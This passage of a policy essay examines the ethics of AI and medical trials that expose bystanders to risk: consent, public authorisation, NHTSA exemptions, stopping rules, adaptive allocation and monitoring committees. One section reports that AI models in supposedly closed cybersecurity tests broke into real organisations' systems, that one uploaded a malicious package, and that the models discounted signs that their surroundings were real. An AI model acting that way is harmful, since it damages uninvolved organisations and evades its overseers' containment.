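The strength of this argument depends on who the residents are. Herzberg was on foot and, according to the local fire department, had no home address. Someone in her position is more exposed to the risk from the cars than most people and is among the least likely to become a paying passenger. She might have benefited if automated cars eventually hit fewer pedestrians, but that benefit was distant and uncertain, while the risk was immediate.

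An organiser can make a trial fairer by offering some benefit to the people it puts at risk. In Tempe, the changes after the crash mostly restricted pedestrians. The road's central reservation had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs forbade crossing there and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs. That probably makes the road safer, but a new crossing would also have benefited pedestrians.

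### Public authorisation

If individual bystanders cannot consent, perhaps a public body can decide for them. The obvious candidate is the ethics board that already reviews the study. Resnik and Sharp argued in 2006 that boards should consider risks to people the research directly affects, because researchers have a general duty to avoid doing harm.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman's *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007) describes a board at the University of Wisconsin that had to decide whether surgeons could transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient. The patient had little to lose, but the liver might have carried a new infection into the human population. After receiving assurance that other parties knew about the danger to the public, the board considered only the risks to the patient.

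Hausman thought that local review boards should protect research participants, while representative institutions should set the criteria for protecting bystanders. Local boards cannot set general policy, and much dangerous research never reaches them because it involves no human subjects. Having to protect everyone might also lead them to protect participants less well. Most importantly, in Hausman's view, bystanders need stricter criteria than participants because they have not consented and usually get nothing in return.

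Steel goes further and argues that researchers who follow the law of a democratic state already have the community's permission. Consulting residents can improve a study, but it does not need their separate consent. He adds that it would be hard to say whose consent counts. His example is a French trial of an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. The results mattered to gay men in general, but resistance to the antibiotic could affect everyone who is sexually active. Similarly, the residents along a test route have a special interest in automated cars, but so does everyone else who may one day share a road with them.

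Public authorisation is the most promising of these grounds for AI trials, but it requires that the public's representatives have considered the risk. Arizona's governor had permitted the tests, yet officials had no information with which to judge them. A further problem is that an exemption sets aside a protection the legislature enacted. The public learned of Utah's agreement with Doctronic well after officials had signed it. People can hold a government to account only for decisions they know about, so the authority should publish an exemption and the reasons for it before the trial starts.

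Even a well-informed majority may impose a large risk on the few people who live beside the test route. Authorisation therefore needs to limit the risk to any one person. Steel also accepts that some governments treat a minority so badly that they cannot give permission on its behalf. He limits this exception to serious failures, because every state has marginalised groups, and a lower threshold would also invalidate its laws on traffic, housing and tax.

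Seema Shah said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for protecting bystanders. *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) draws on their work for the Zika panel. It proposes that agencies that fund research look out for substantial risks to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and for contentious risks in studies of uncertain value. A panel of outside experts would then review the study and publish its opinion. An authority that grants exemptions for AI could do the same, and its panel should include people who live or work where the trial will take place.

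### Exemptions for automated vehicles in 2026

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle design, while the states regulate how people operate vehicles. California used this power to suspend the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Many federal design standards assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel or mirrors cannot meet them all.

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains that manufacturers can apply for an exemption lasting two or three years. Each manufacturer may sell up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. NHTSA requires it to show that they are as safe as vehicles that meet the standards and that the exemption is in the public interest. A separate programme covers demonstrations, and the agency extended it to American-built vehicles in 2025.

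Zoox, which builds robotaxis without manual controls, applied in August 2025 for permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years. The public had until 10 April 2026 to comment, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA granted an exemption on 30 July, the first for a passenger vehicle of this kind under the main programme. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, describes the main conditions:

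- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
- Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases.
- It must report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and must send data and video after a crash.
- NHTSA may change, suspend or revoke the authorisation at its discretion, and can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

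This is far more than Arizona required of Uber. The agency will also see when the software changes, which Utah's agreement does not ensure for Doctronic. The legal tests match some of the grounds above, since requiring equivalent safety sets an upper limit on risk and the public interest is a form of social value.

However, NHTSA's finding concerned *overall* safety, which can improve even as risk shifts from one group to another. In an invented example, a fleet of ordinary taxis injures ten passengers and ten pedestrians a year, while the same number of robotaxis injures four passengers and 14 pedestrians. The robotaxis cause fewer injuries overall, 18 instead of 20, but injure 40 per cent more pedestrians. Since pedestrians did not choose the service, the company should have to show that its vehicles are as safe for them as for its passengers.

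The cap also limits exposure only loosely, because it applies to the number of vehicles and not to the miles they drive or the people they pass. Granting Zoox's request would allow up to 5,000 robotaxis over two years, whereas Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe.

The conditions attached to exemptions may not last, either. NHTSA is rewriting its design standards and expects that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. It would be sensible to stop requiring a sun visor in a car with no driver, but the reporting duties and the power to stop the fleet come with the exemption and could disappear with it unless the agency writes them into permanent rules. NHTSA has started work on performance standards for automated driving, while bills in Congress appear to have stalled.

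### Tests that were meant to be closed

Organisers may overlook bystanders if they believe a test cannot reach anyone outside it. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

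The risk extended to the organisations whose systems the models entered and, potentially, to anyone who relied on those systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers might have downloaded it. None of these people or organisations had agreed to take part. The testers had no reason to ask them, because the plan involved no outsiders. The public learned what had happened only from the later disclosures.

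These tests reached the real world by accident, when containment failed, and no authority had granted an exemption for them. In the Zika case, an independent panel considered the danger to third parties before researchers infected anyone. A dangerous test of an AI system needs the same scrutiny, from someone other than the team that built the test environment. The organisers should also decide beforehand how they will detect an escape and how quickly they will tell the people affected. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so outsiders cannot rely on the system to notice the mistake and stop.

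### Choosing whom to test on

A trial can keep every risk low and still choose its subjects unfairly. The Belmont Report objected to selecting people because they are easy to reach or in a weak position, rather than for reasons related to the research question.

Emergency trials without consent enrol whoever is badly injured near a participating hospital. The surveys that Feldman and colleagues collected under-represented men and Black Americans, so researchers hear too little from some of the people who face the risk. Most of the patients enrolled are men, which need not be unfair, since men may suffer more of the injuries under study, but it is a good reason to consult more men.

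Companies have more freedom in choosing where to test AI, but they don't seem to choose only the places with the weakest rules. Arizona set no conditions, and in June 2019 another 21 states had no regulations on testing automated vehicles. Yet the NTSB also reported that 62 companies held permits to test with an operator in California, which required operator training and earlier tests under controlled conditions. In Pennsylvania, where permits were voluntary, all six companies testing there had obtained one. A state can apparently require safeguards without losing the tests, which undermines the excuse that a poor or ambitious place has to offer lax rules.

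*Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it can happen even when both sides gain. Two trials in the early 2000s show how hard it can be to distinguish exploitation from legitimate selection of participants. Researchers planned to test whether a drug already used against HIV could prevent infection by enrolling female sex workers in Cambodia and women at high risk in Cameroon. They chose these groups because infection was common in them, which would make an effect easier to detect. But a sex workers' union in Cambodia wanted insurance after the trial, and the American funder could not commit money for it. The authorities in both countries cancelled the trials amid public controversy and false rumours, as Steel recounts.

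The union's complaint was reasonable, because its members would have borne risks for a drug that might mainly benefit others, with no assurance of help if something went wrong later. But the cancellation also meant that women at high risk of HIV lost a chance to take part, and it delayed research that might have protected women like them.

Leaving people out of an AI trial can also harm them if the product is later used around them. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and a company that tested only where everyone uses crosswalks would never discover that fault. People left out of the trial would then encounter the same software after its launch, probably with no operator in the car.

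One way to tell the two complaints apart is to ask whether the organisers would offer the same terms to people with more power to refuse. If a company would test in a rich suburb only with two operators in each car, but uses one in a poorer district, it is taking advantage of the poorer residents. If the terms are the same and the district has the kind of streets the software needs to learn, the choice of district is easier to defend. Organisers can usually correct exploitation by improving the terms, without withdrawing the trial. Uber could have run tests in Tempe with a second operator and working emergency brakes, and still have learned how people there cross the road.

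## Rules for stopping a trial

Better terms make a trial fairer, but the system being tested may still prove dangerous. A *stopping rule* is a criterion, fixed before a trial begins, for ending or pausing it based on its results. Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists safety benchmarks without giving values for them, and it contains no stopping rule in this sense.

### Why the rule has to come first

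A stopping criterion written before anyone has seen the results can allow for some harm that happens by coincidence, so the company cannot argue cases away one at a time. Suppose three patients bleed seriously after software renews their blood thinners. The company may point out that the first was 84, that the second was also taking aspirin, and that the third might have bled anyway. Each explanation may be true, but nobody searches the records of the patients who did well for reasons to discount them too.

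A rule also prevents the opposite mistake of acting on a difference that chance produced. Researchers usually measure this danger with a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two treatments were equally good. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is below 5 per cent. If they look at the data once, they have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If they look five times and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14 per cent. It would be 23 per cent if each look used only new data, but later looks include the earlier results. Software companies face the same problem when they compare two versions of a product on their users. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* puts the false alarm rate above 8 per cent with two looks and above 11 per cent with four.

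*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of two treatments that each worked 30 per cent of the time. When each group had 143 patients, the treatment had worked for 45 people in one and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference of 11 percentage points. With 142 patients per group, the difference had not been significant. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 people, but this was only 4.5 percentage points and could easily have arisen by chance. Anyone who checked the results daily could have wrongly concluded that one treatment was better.

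### Harm, benefit and futility

Researchers stop a trial for *harm* when the new treatment appears to injure people more than its likely benefit could justify. In a trial of atabecestat, a drug meant to delay Alzheimer's disease, they halted dosing after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people, because some had developed signs of serious liver damage. They followed the participants for another six months, and the final analysis confirmed that the drug had also worsened people's thinking. Researchers should therefore keep monitoring participants after stopping a treatment.

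Organisers stop a trial for *benefit* when the new treatment is doing so much better that withholding it from anyone seems wrong. A Brazilian trial tested a procedure that physically removes the clot causing a stroke. Its first planned analysis, after 174 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up, showed much less disability among those who had the procedure. The organisers stopped enrolling at 221 patients instead of 690.

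*Futility* means the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues to the end. The organisers may set a threshold in advance, typically stopping if the chance of a significant final result falls below 10 to 20 per cent. An American trial of intensive blood sugar control in stroke patients was stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400. About 20.5 per cent of the intensively treated patients had recovered well, compared with 21.6 per cent of the others. Participants accept risk and inconvenience partly so that others can learn something, and this reason no longer applies once there is little left to learn from the trial.

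### Three boundaries

Statisticians control false alarms by requiring stronger evidence at each look at the data than they would from a single analysis. The table shows how low the p-value must be to stop a trial with five evenly spaced looks under three widely used boundaries. The boundaries are named after the statisticians who proposed them.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
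|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| Third | 0.016 | 0.0084 | 0.001 |
| Fourth | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Final | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

To stop the trial at look *k* of five under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the difference between the groups must exceed 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors. A standard error measures how much chance alone usually moves the result. The threshold falls from 4.56 standard errors at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

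The boundaries differ in how far they favour the people in the trial over those who will rely on its results. Pocock's makes it easiest to stop early, which favours participants in the group that is doing worse. However, it relies more on small early samples and requires a stricter final test, so a p-value of 0.03 at the end no longer counts as significant. O'Brien-Fleming makes it almost impossible to stop at the first look, so early participants stay in the trial largely for the sake of a reliable answer, though the boundary relaxes as evidence accumulates. Haybittle-Peto allows an early stop only for overwhelming evidence and leaves the final test unchanged, which raises the overall false alarm rate slightly above 5 per cent.

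The choice of stopping rule can affect hundreds of people. The Brazilian trial's rule allowed it to stop at the first analysis with a p-value of 0.004. Under either the O'Brien-Fleming or the Haybittle-Peto rule, it would have continued and might have enrolled another 469 patients, about half of whom would not have had the procedure. In the A/B testing simulations, one extra analysis under the O'Brien-Fleming rule raised the maximum sample size only slightly, from 500 to at most 519.

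These boundaries suit claims of benefit, where a false positive may lead doctors to give thousands of people a useless treatment, but they are too demanding for harm. A trial should be able to stop for harm on weaker evidence than it needs to stop for benefit. In the trial of the blood substitute DCLHb, the p-value for the higher death rate among treated patients was between 0.002 and 0.003, so a committee bound by the Haybittle-Peto threshold would have had to keep enrolling patients.

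### What a clean record can show

Many AI pilots have no comparison group, and their worst harms are rare. Organisers may then point out that nothing has gone wrong so far, but how reassuring this is depends on the number of cases.

Suppose each case carries the same probability *p* of serious harm, independently of the others. The probability that *n* cases all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, since a higher rate would make the clean record very surprising:

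- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small

A run of 250 cases without harm rules out only harm rates above 1.2 per cent, and 1,250 such cases rule out only rates above 0.24 per cent. Doctronic's original plan had 250 patients in its first phase and 1,250 in its first two phases together. Software that seriously harmed one patient in 500 would have a 61 per cent chance of harming nobody in the first 250 cases, but it would harm about 200 people over 100,000 renewals.

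A physician approves each of the first 250 prescriptions, so officials could learn more by counting the mistakes physicians caught and asking how many would have caused serious harm.

Road deaths are so rare that the same calculation calls for impractically long trials. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculated that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take around 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

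Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so just under four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human injury rate. A road trial should therefore set its numerical limits on injuries and less serious crashes. Deaths may not follow the same pattern, because a system might avoid most small collisions and still fail badly in a few unusual situations. A single death is weak evidence about the death rate, but it is a good reason to pause the trial and find out what happened.

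### A worked rule for harm

A clean record is easy to interpret, but a stopping rule must also cover what to do after one harm, or three. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a method for making such decisions, the *sequential probability ratio test*, which factories used to check production during the Second World War. It needs no comparison group and allows a decision after every case.

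Suppose officials decide that serious harm in 0.5 per cent of cases is acceptable and that 2 per cent is not. They accept a 5 per cent chance of stopping an acceptable system (a *false stop*) and a 10 per cent chance of clearing an unacceptable one (a *missed harm*). After each case they update a ratio, which starts at 1 and measures how much better the results fit a rate of 2 per cent than a rate of 0.5 per cent:

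- A harm multiplies the ratio by 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4.
- A case without harm multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.995 = 0.98492.
- The trial stops if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18.
- The system passes if the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.1053.

Two harms can raise the ratio to 16 at most, so they never stop the trial. Three raise it to 64, and each clean case then lowers it a little. With 83 clean cases the ratio is 18.1, which is high enough to stop the trial, but with 84 it is 17.9, which is too low. Three harms therefore stop the trial if they occur within the first 86 cases. With no harms, the ratio is 0.1056 after 148 cases and 0.1040 after 149, so the system passes at case 149.

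| Serious harms so far | Stop if they occur within the first | Otherwise, pass after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 149 cases |
| 1 | – | 241 cases |
| 2 | – | 333 cases |
| 3 | 86 cases | 425 cases |
| 4 | 178 cases | 518 cases |

Direct calculation confirms that the rule separates the two kinds of system. The chance of three or more harms in the first 86 cases is about 25 per cent at the unacceptable rate of 2 per cent, and under 1 per cent at the acceptable rate of 0.5 per cent. The chance of passing at case 149 is 5 per cent at the unacceptable rate and 47 per cent at the acceptable one. Wald's formulas are slightly approximate, but the true error rates cannot be much worse than planned. Any set of results that stops the trial is at least 18 times as probable at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one, so false stops cannot exceed one in 18, or 5.6 per cent. By the same reasoning, missed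 harms cannot exceed 10.5 per cent.

By the earlier formula, 149 cases without harm rule out only harm rates above 3/149, or 2 per cent, so a pass at case 149 does not show that the system meets the 0.5 per cent standard. The officials also made an ethical choice when they accepted a higher chance of a missed harm than of a false stop. A false stop takes up the company's time and may delay a useful service, but a missed harm injures patients who never agreed to bear that risk. If the two error rates were reversed, two harms in the first 36 cases would stop the trial, and a system with no harms would need 191 cases to pass instead of 149. Halving the chance of a missed harm seems worth the 42 extra cases.

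Wald's test can also take a long time if the true rate lies between the two chosen values. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this is one reason medical researchers rarely use it. An authority can solve this by capping the number of cases, but it should not pass a system that reaches the cap without a decision.

### One baby in the control group

Some researchers want to do more for participants than stop a trial once the evidence is strong. An *adaptive* trial can make each new participant more likely to receive the treatment that has done better so far. The idea is attractive when the worse treatment probably means death.

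Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through an artificial lung. By the early 1980s doctors had used it on newborn babies who were dying of lung failure, and more than half had survived. A team at the University of Michigan wanted a randomised trial but was reluctant to withhold a treatment it expected to save lives. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes the team's solution, which works like drawing balls from an urn.

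The urn began with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. The team put each ball back after drawing it. They added an ECMO ball whenever a baby survived with ECMO or died with conventional treatment, and a conventional ball whenever a baby survived with conventional treatment or died with ECMO. Once they had added ten balls of one kind, they would stop randomising and use that treatment.

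The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, which made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO. Every later draw selected ECMO, and all of those babies survived to leave hospital. Randomisation ended after ten babies, and two more then received ECMO, bringing the totals to eleven babies treated with ECMO and one treated conventionally.

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that ECMO improves survival. According to Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, critics replied that one death is almost no evidence of how babies fare with conventional treatment, especially as that baby was the most severely ill of the twelve. The Michigan team had based its expectations on past patients, and it conceded that starting the randomization with two or three balls for each treatment would have been better.

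Ware and his colleagues ran a second trial at two Harvard hospitals. They randomised babies equally between the two treatments until four had died in one group, then gave every later baby the other treatment. Hospital records had led them to expect about 20 per cent of babies to survive with conventional treatment, but six of the ten who received it survived, so the records had been a poor guide, as the critics feared. ECMO still looked better, because all nine babies randomised to it survived, as did 19 of the 20 who received it afterwards.

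The statistician Donald Berry argued in a published comment that the second trial had been unethical because there was already ample evidence for ECMO. He also noted that the Michigan babies had generally been sicker than the Harvard ones, so the Harvard survival rate did not discredit the older records. Ware thought the second trial necessary but agreed that randomising beyond the fourth death would have been hard to defend. He calculated that someone who initially thought ECMO equally likely to be better, the same or worse should by then have seen only a 1 per cent chance that it was worse.

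A larger British trial followed in the 1990s. According to REF's *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborn babies*, a case study for Britain's national research assessment, 63 of 93 babies survived in the ECMO group and 38 of 92 in the other. The data monitoring committee stopped recruitment two months early. At the ECMO group's survival rate, about 24 more babies in the other group would have lived. The Michigan design gave only one participant the worse treatment, but it left enough doubt that later trials assigned many more babies to that treatment.

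### Should a trial favour the better treatment?

Defenders of adaptive allocation argue that it respects participants because it makes each one less likely to receive the worse treatment. The philosopher Alex London also thinks it is compatible with equipoise, because as long as some informed experts still favour each treatment, a higher or lower chance of receiving one of them doesn't wrong anyone.

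It is hard to explain why early results should change the odds of receiving each treatment. Results too weak to show which treatment is better give little reason to change the odds, and if the results are strong enough, nobody should receive the worse treatment. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Sim, 2019) quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who argued that the next patient should then get the better treatment "not just with high probability, but with certainty". Adaptive allocation instead keeps giving a few people a treatment that looks increasingly bad, for the sake of the results. Defenders could reply that evidence comes in degrees and that the odds should reflect this, but that argument concerns what is best for the group, not for each person in it.

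Sim also objects that people who join early have roughly even odds of getting the better treatment while those who join late have much better odds, and that the sickest patients cannot wait. A trial that splits its participants unevenly usually needs more people. If results are equally variable in both groups, a trial with a three-to-one split needs 267 people to match the precision of 200 split evenly. Only 67 of them would receive the worse treatment, instead of 100, though Sim warns that an adaptive trial can sometimes give it to more people than a fixed one would. Enrolling the extra people also delays the answer for everyone outside the trial.

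Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, concluded that outcome-adaptive allocation lacks its supposed ethical advantage in trials of two treatments and in early research. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, are more sympathetic, arguing that adaptive designs differ too much for a general verdict and that recent methods address some older criticisms. Cancer researchers have used such designs to learn which groups of patients benefit from which drugs.

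Robertson and colleagues report that a version of the idea is very widely used in machine learning, so AI companies are likely to find it familiar. Online services routinely send more users to the version that performs better. But *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* points out that the method helps only if early results arrive quickly and reliably predict the final ones. A trial of emergency-call software can show within hours whether a caller's companion was in cardiac arrest. A trial of prescription renewals quickly shows whether patients are satisfied, but not whether they stay well. If the odds of assignment depended on satisfaction, the trial would assign more patients to whichever system approved renewals most readily, including renewals that it should have refused.

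### Why early success looks better than it is

A trial that stops early for benefit tends to exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a new treatment works for 50 per cent of patients and the standard one for 40 per cent, a true difference of 10 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, chance typically moves the observed difference by about 7 points. Pocock's boundary allows the trial to stop for benefit at this stage only if the observed difference is at least about 17 points, so every trial that does so will overstate the true difference.

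Mueller, Montori and colleagues, in *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit*, warn that stopping early can greatly exaggerate a treatment's benefit if few patients have yet had the outcome being measured, such as recovery or death. In a comparison of real trials on the same questions, relative risks in trials that stopped early were on average 0.71 times those in trials that did not, which made the treatments look considerably more effective. The gap was just as large among trials that had followed a formal stopping rule. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials so that they could compare the apparent benefit with the true one, which is known in a simulation.

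Berry, Carlin and Connor denied in a letter that early stopping leads to substantive bias. Scott Berry and Connor worked for a company that designs adaptive trials, but their argument has merit. Averaged over every trial run under a sound rule, including those that continued because their early results were modest, most of the exaggeration cancels out. But a doctor or minister who hears that a trial stopped early for success is seeing a result that probably exaggerates the benefit.

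In an AI pilot, the equivalent of stopping for benefit is to reduce human review or make the exemption permanent because the early figures look good. Later performance will probably be worse than those figures, even if the software has not changed, so the authority should keep measuring outcomes after it relaxes the safeguards. In the Brazilian stroke trial, the early result became easier to trust because the estimated benefit barely changed once researchers added the 47 patients who were still being followed at the first analysis.

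### What changes when the system is software

The calculations for rare harms assume that every case tests the same thing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who noted on a mailing list for safety engineers that the argument from accident-free driving requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. A company may update its software every week, whereas a drug's formula does not change halfway through a trial. If, after 140 clean cases, Doctronic changed its system to approve renewals more readily, nine more clean cases would satisfy Wald's rule but provide very little evidence about the new version.

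Restarting the count after every change is safest, but it could punish a company for fixing a dangerous fault. The authority could let urgent fixes take effect immediately if a human reviews the new version's decisions until it has built up its own record. The company can save other changes for planned releases. It should not use the old record for any task that a change might affect.

The system's agreement with physicians can be measured the same day, so a fall in agreement is a useful early warning. However, high agreement cannot replace a count of the people who came to harm. A pass mark of 98 per cent still allows 20 disagreements in 1,000 cases, which might all be harmless or might include several fatal mistakes. Measuring agreement also cannot reveal what the patient never mentioned.

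That count misses any harm that nobody reports. Suppose the software seriously harms 2 per cent of patients, but only one in four of those harmed connects the injury with the renewal and reports it. Officials will see a rate of 0.5 per cent, which is the acceptable rate in the worked example, and Wald's rule would pass this dangerous system about 19 times in 20. Studying more cases would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Someone has to contact patients, or check hospital and pharmacy records, instead of waiting for complaints.

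Harms also take time to appear. A service that handles ten renewals a day reaches case 149 in about two weeks, when most of its patients have barely started a 90-day supply. A case should count as harmless only after the patient has finished the supply and someone has checked how they are, but a harm should count as soon as anyone learns of it.

Finally, a single software error can affect many patients at once. A faulty rule in a chatbot affects every patient to whom it applies, while a doctor's misunderstanding about a drug affects only that doctor's patients. Reviewers could see 149 error-free blood pressure renewals and still miss an error that affects only people taking blood thinners, so Utah was right to require a separate count for each group of medications. A shared fault can also harm hundreds of people between data reviews, so the stopping rule has to limit how many people the system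 can reach before someone checks the results.

### What a usable rule would contain

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, asks researchers to explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. One of its examples gives the timing of a single interim analysis and the exact thresholds for success and futility. An authority that grants an exemption could demand the same precision before the first patient takes part. The table shows a possible rule for software that renews prescriptions.

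| What the rule must fix | A possible term |
|---|---|
| Which harms count | Any death or hospital admission that an outside doctor thinks the renewal may have caused |
| When a case counts as clean | After the supply has ended and someone has checked on the patient |
| Acceptable and unacceptable rates | Set for each group of drugs, by comparison with usual care |
| Chances of error | A missed harm no more likely than a false stop |
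| When to look | After every reported harm and every 50 completed cases |
| Limit on exposure | At most 50 patients per group of drugs whose outcome is still unknown |
| Events that pause the trial at once | One death, or two similar serious errors |
| Updates | A new count for every task the change could affect |
| What happens after a stop | Physicians review every renewal first, and contact patients who still have tablets |

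The figures are illustrations, and a different drug list would justify different ones. Utah's automatic return to physician review in its newer diagnostic pilots and the reporting conditions on Zoox's robotaxis already provide parts of such a rule, but neither sets a limit on the number of less serious events.

Ciolino and colleagues advise against making stopping thresholds binding, because a monitoring committee should weigh them against everything else it knows, including results from other trials. That is sensible in a drug trial with an independent committee, but organisers who want a pilot to succeed could use the same discretion to explain bad results away. A compromise is to pause the pilot automatically when a threshold is crossed, then let people judge whether to resume and publish their reasons. An unnecessary pause does little harm if patients can still get their tablets, so the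 plan should guarantee enough physicians to take over every renewal on the day the software stops.

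## Who may grant an exemption and who may end it

Someone has to apply a stopping rule and decide what happens after a pause. In Utah, one office recruits companies, negotiates their exemptions, reviews their results and decides whether they may continue. Its programme looks successful if the pilots become useful services, and ending a pilot early suggests that the office chose badly.

Letting the same officials grant an exemption and decide when to end it can cause trouble even when everyone acts in good faith. Results close to a threshold usually allow more than one reading, and officials who have publicly championed a pilot have a reason to prefer the more favorable one. Combining the roles also has advantages, because the people who negotiated an agreement know the system well and can act without first persuading another agency. A separate monitor who gets no credit for a trial's benefits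 may also be too quick to stop it. In medical trials, the sponsor stays in charge of the trial, but somebody else is given the results.

### How medicine separates the roles

A data monitoring committee typically has three to seven members, including doctors who treat the disease and at least one statistician. Some add an ethicist or a patient representative. Members should have no financial stake in the result and no part in running the trial. Before they see any data, they and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets out when the committee will meet, which results should prompt it to recommend stopping the trial, and who may read its reports.

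A statistician from outside the trial team prepares the unblinded results, which show how patients on each treatment are doing. The sponsor's staff can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and missing data, but they leave before the committee discusses the unblinded results. The committee then advises the sponsor to continue, change, pause or stop the trial, normally without revealing the figures. The sponsor may reject the advice, but the regulator can halt the trial on its own authority, and an ethics board can withdraw its approval.

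A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows why the sponsor should not see or use the figures early. The FDA wanted to know whether the drug caused heart attacks and strokes, and the manufacturer, Orexigen, enrolled about 8,900 people. Under the trial's plan, a small group at the company could see the first quarter of the expected results, in confidence, to support its application for approval. In March 2015 Orexigen made those results public in a patent. They appeared to strongly favor the drug, with 35 serious cardiovascular events among people taking it and 59 among those taking a placebo. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, so in the second quarter of the results the drug group had more events than the placebo group, 55 against 43. The trial's leaders ended it early, without establishing whether the drug was safe for the heart.

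Separation can also fail inside the committee. In 1999 the committee for a trial of the painkiller Vioxx let the trial continue after seeing that 79 patients on the drug had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on an older painkiller. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2007 that the chair's family owned more than $70,000 of shares in Merck, the manufacturer, and that he received a consulting contract from the company. These ties do not prove that money affected the decision, since some experts thought the older drug might be protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger, but because of the chair's ties, nobody could be sure that the committee had judged the earlier figures impartially.

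An AI company usually sees every decision its software makes, so few pilots could copy the blinding. But if patients agree, an outside committee could receive their hospital and pharmacy records directly, so the company need not control the information about harm.

### What the SANDBOX Act would do

The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill before the US Senate, would combine the roles of promoter and monitor across the federal government. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in September 2025. Companies could apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for relief from federal rules that restrict their use of AI. The programme's stated purpose is to encourage AI development, jobs and economic opportunity. It does not include finding out which rules are still needed, though under a later section of the bill, OSTP would also recommend rules for repeal.

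Any business under federal jurisdiction could apply for a waiver if it had a base in the United States or planned to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. OSTP's director could also apply for any waiver he thought would advance AI, and companies could then ask to use it. Waivers could cover almost any federal regulation or guidance document. Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that they could not cover statutes, state laws or consumers' rights to sue.

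OSTP would send each application to the agencies responsible for the rules in question. An agency would have 90 days to decide and could request one 30-day extension. To refuse, it would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm was, and why it could not approve part of the request or a modified version. Refusing would therefore take more work than approving or not responding.

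Under the bill, if an agency has not replied after 90 days, the director "shall presume" that it does not object and may proceed. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that an agency's silence would automatically grant the waiver. However, a waiver takes effect only when the company has signed an agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The bill leaves open what happens if an agency that never replied also declines to sign.

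A company could appeal to the director against a refusal, and he would decide within 60 days whether the company had answered the agency's concerns. If so, he could approve the waiver himself. Kraus notes that OSTP would also rule on appeals over its own applications.

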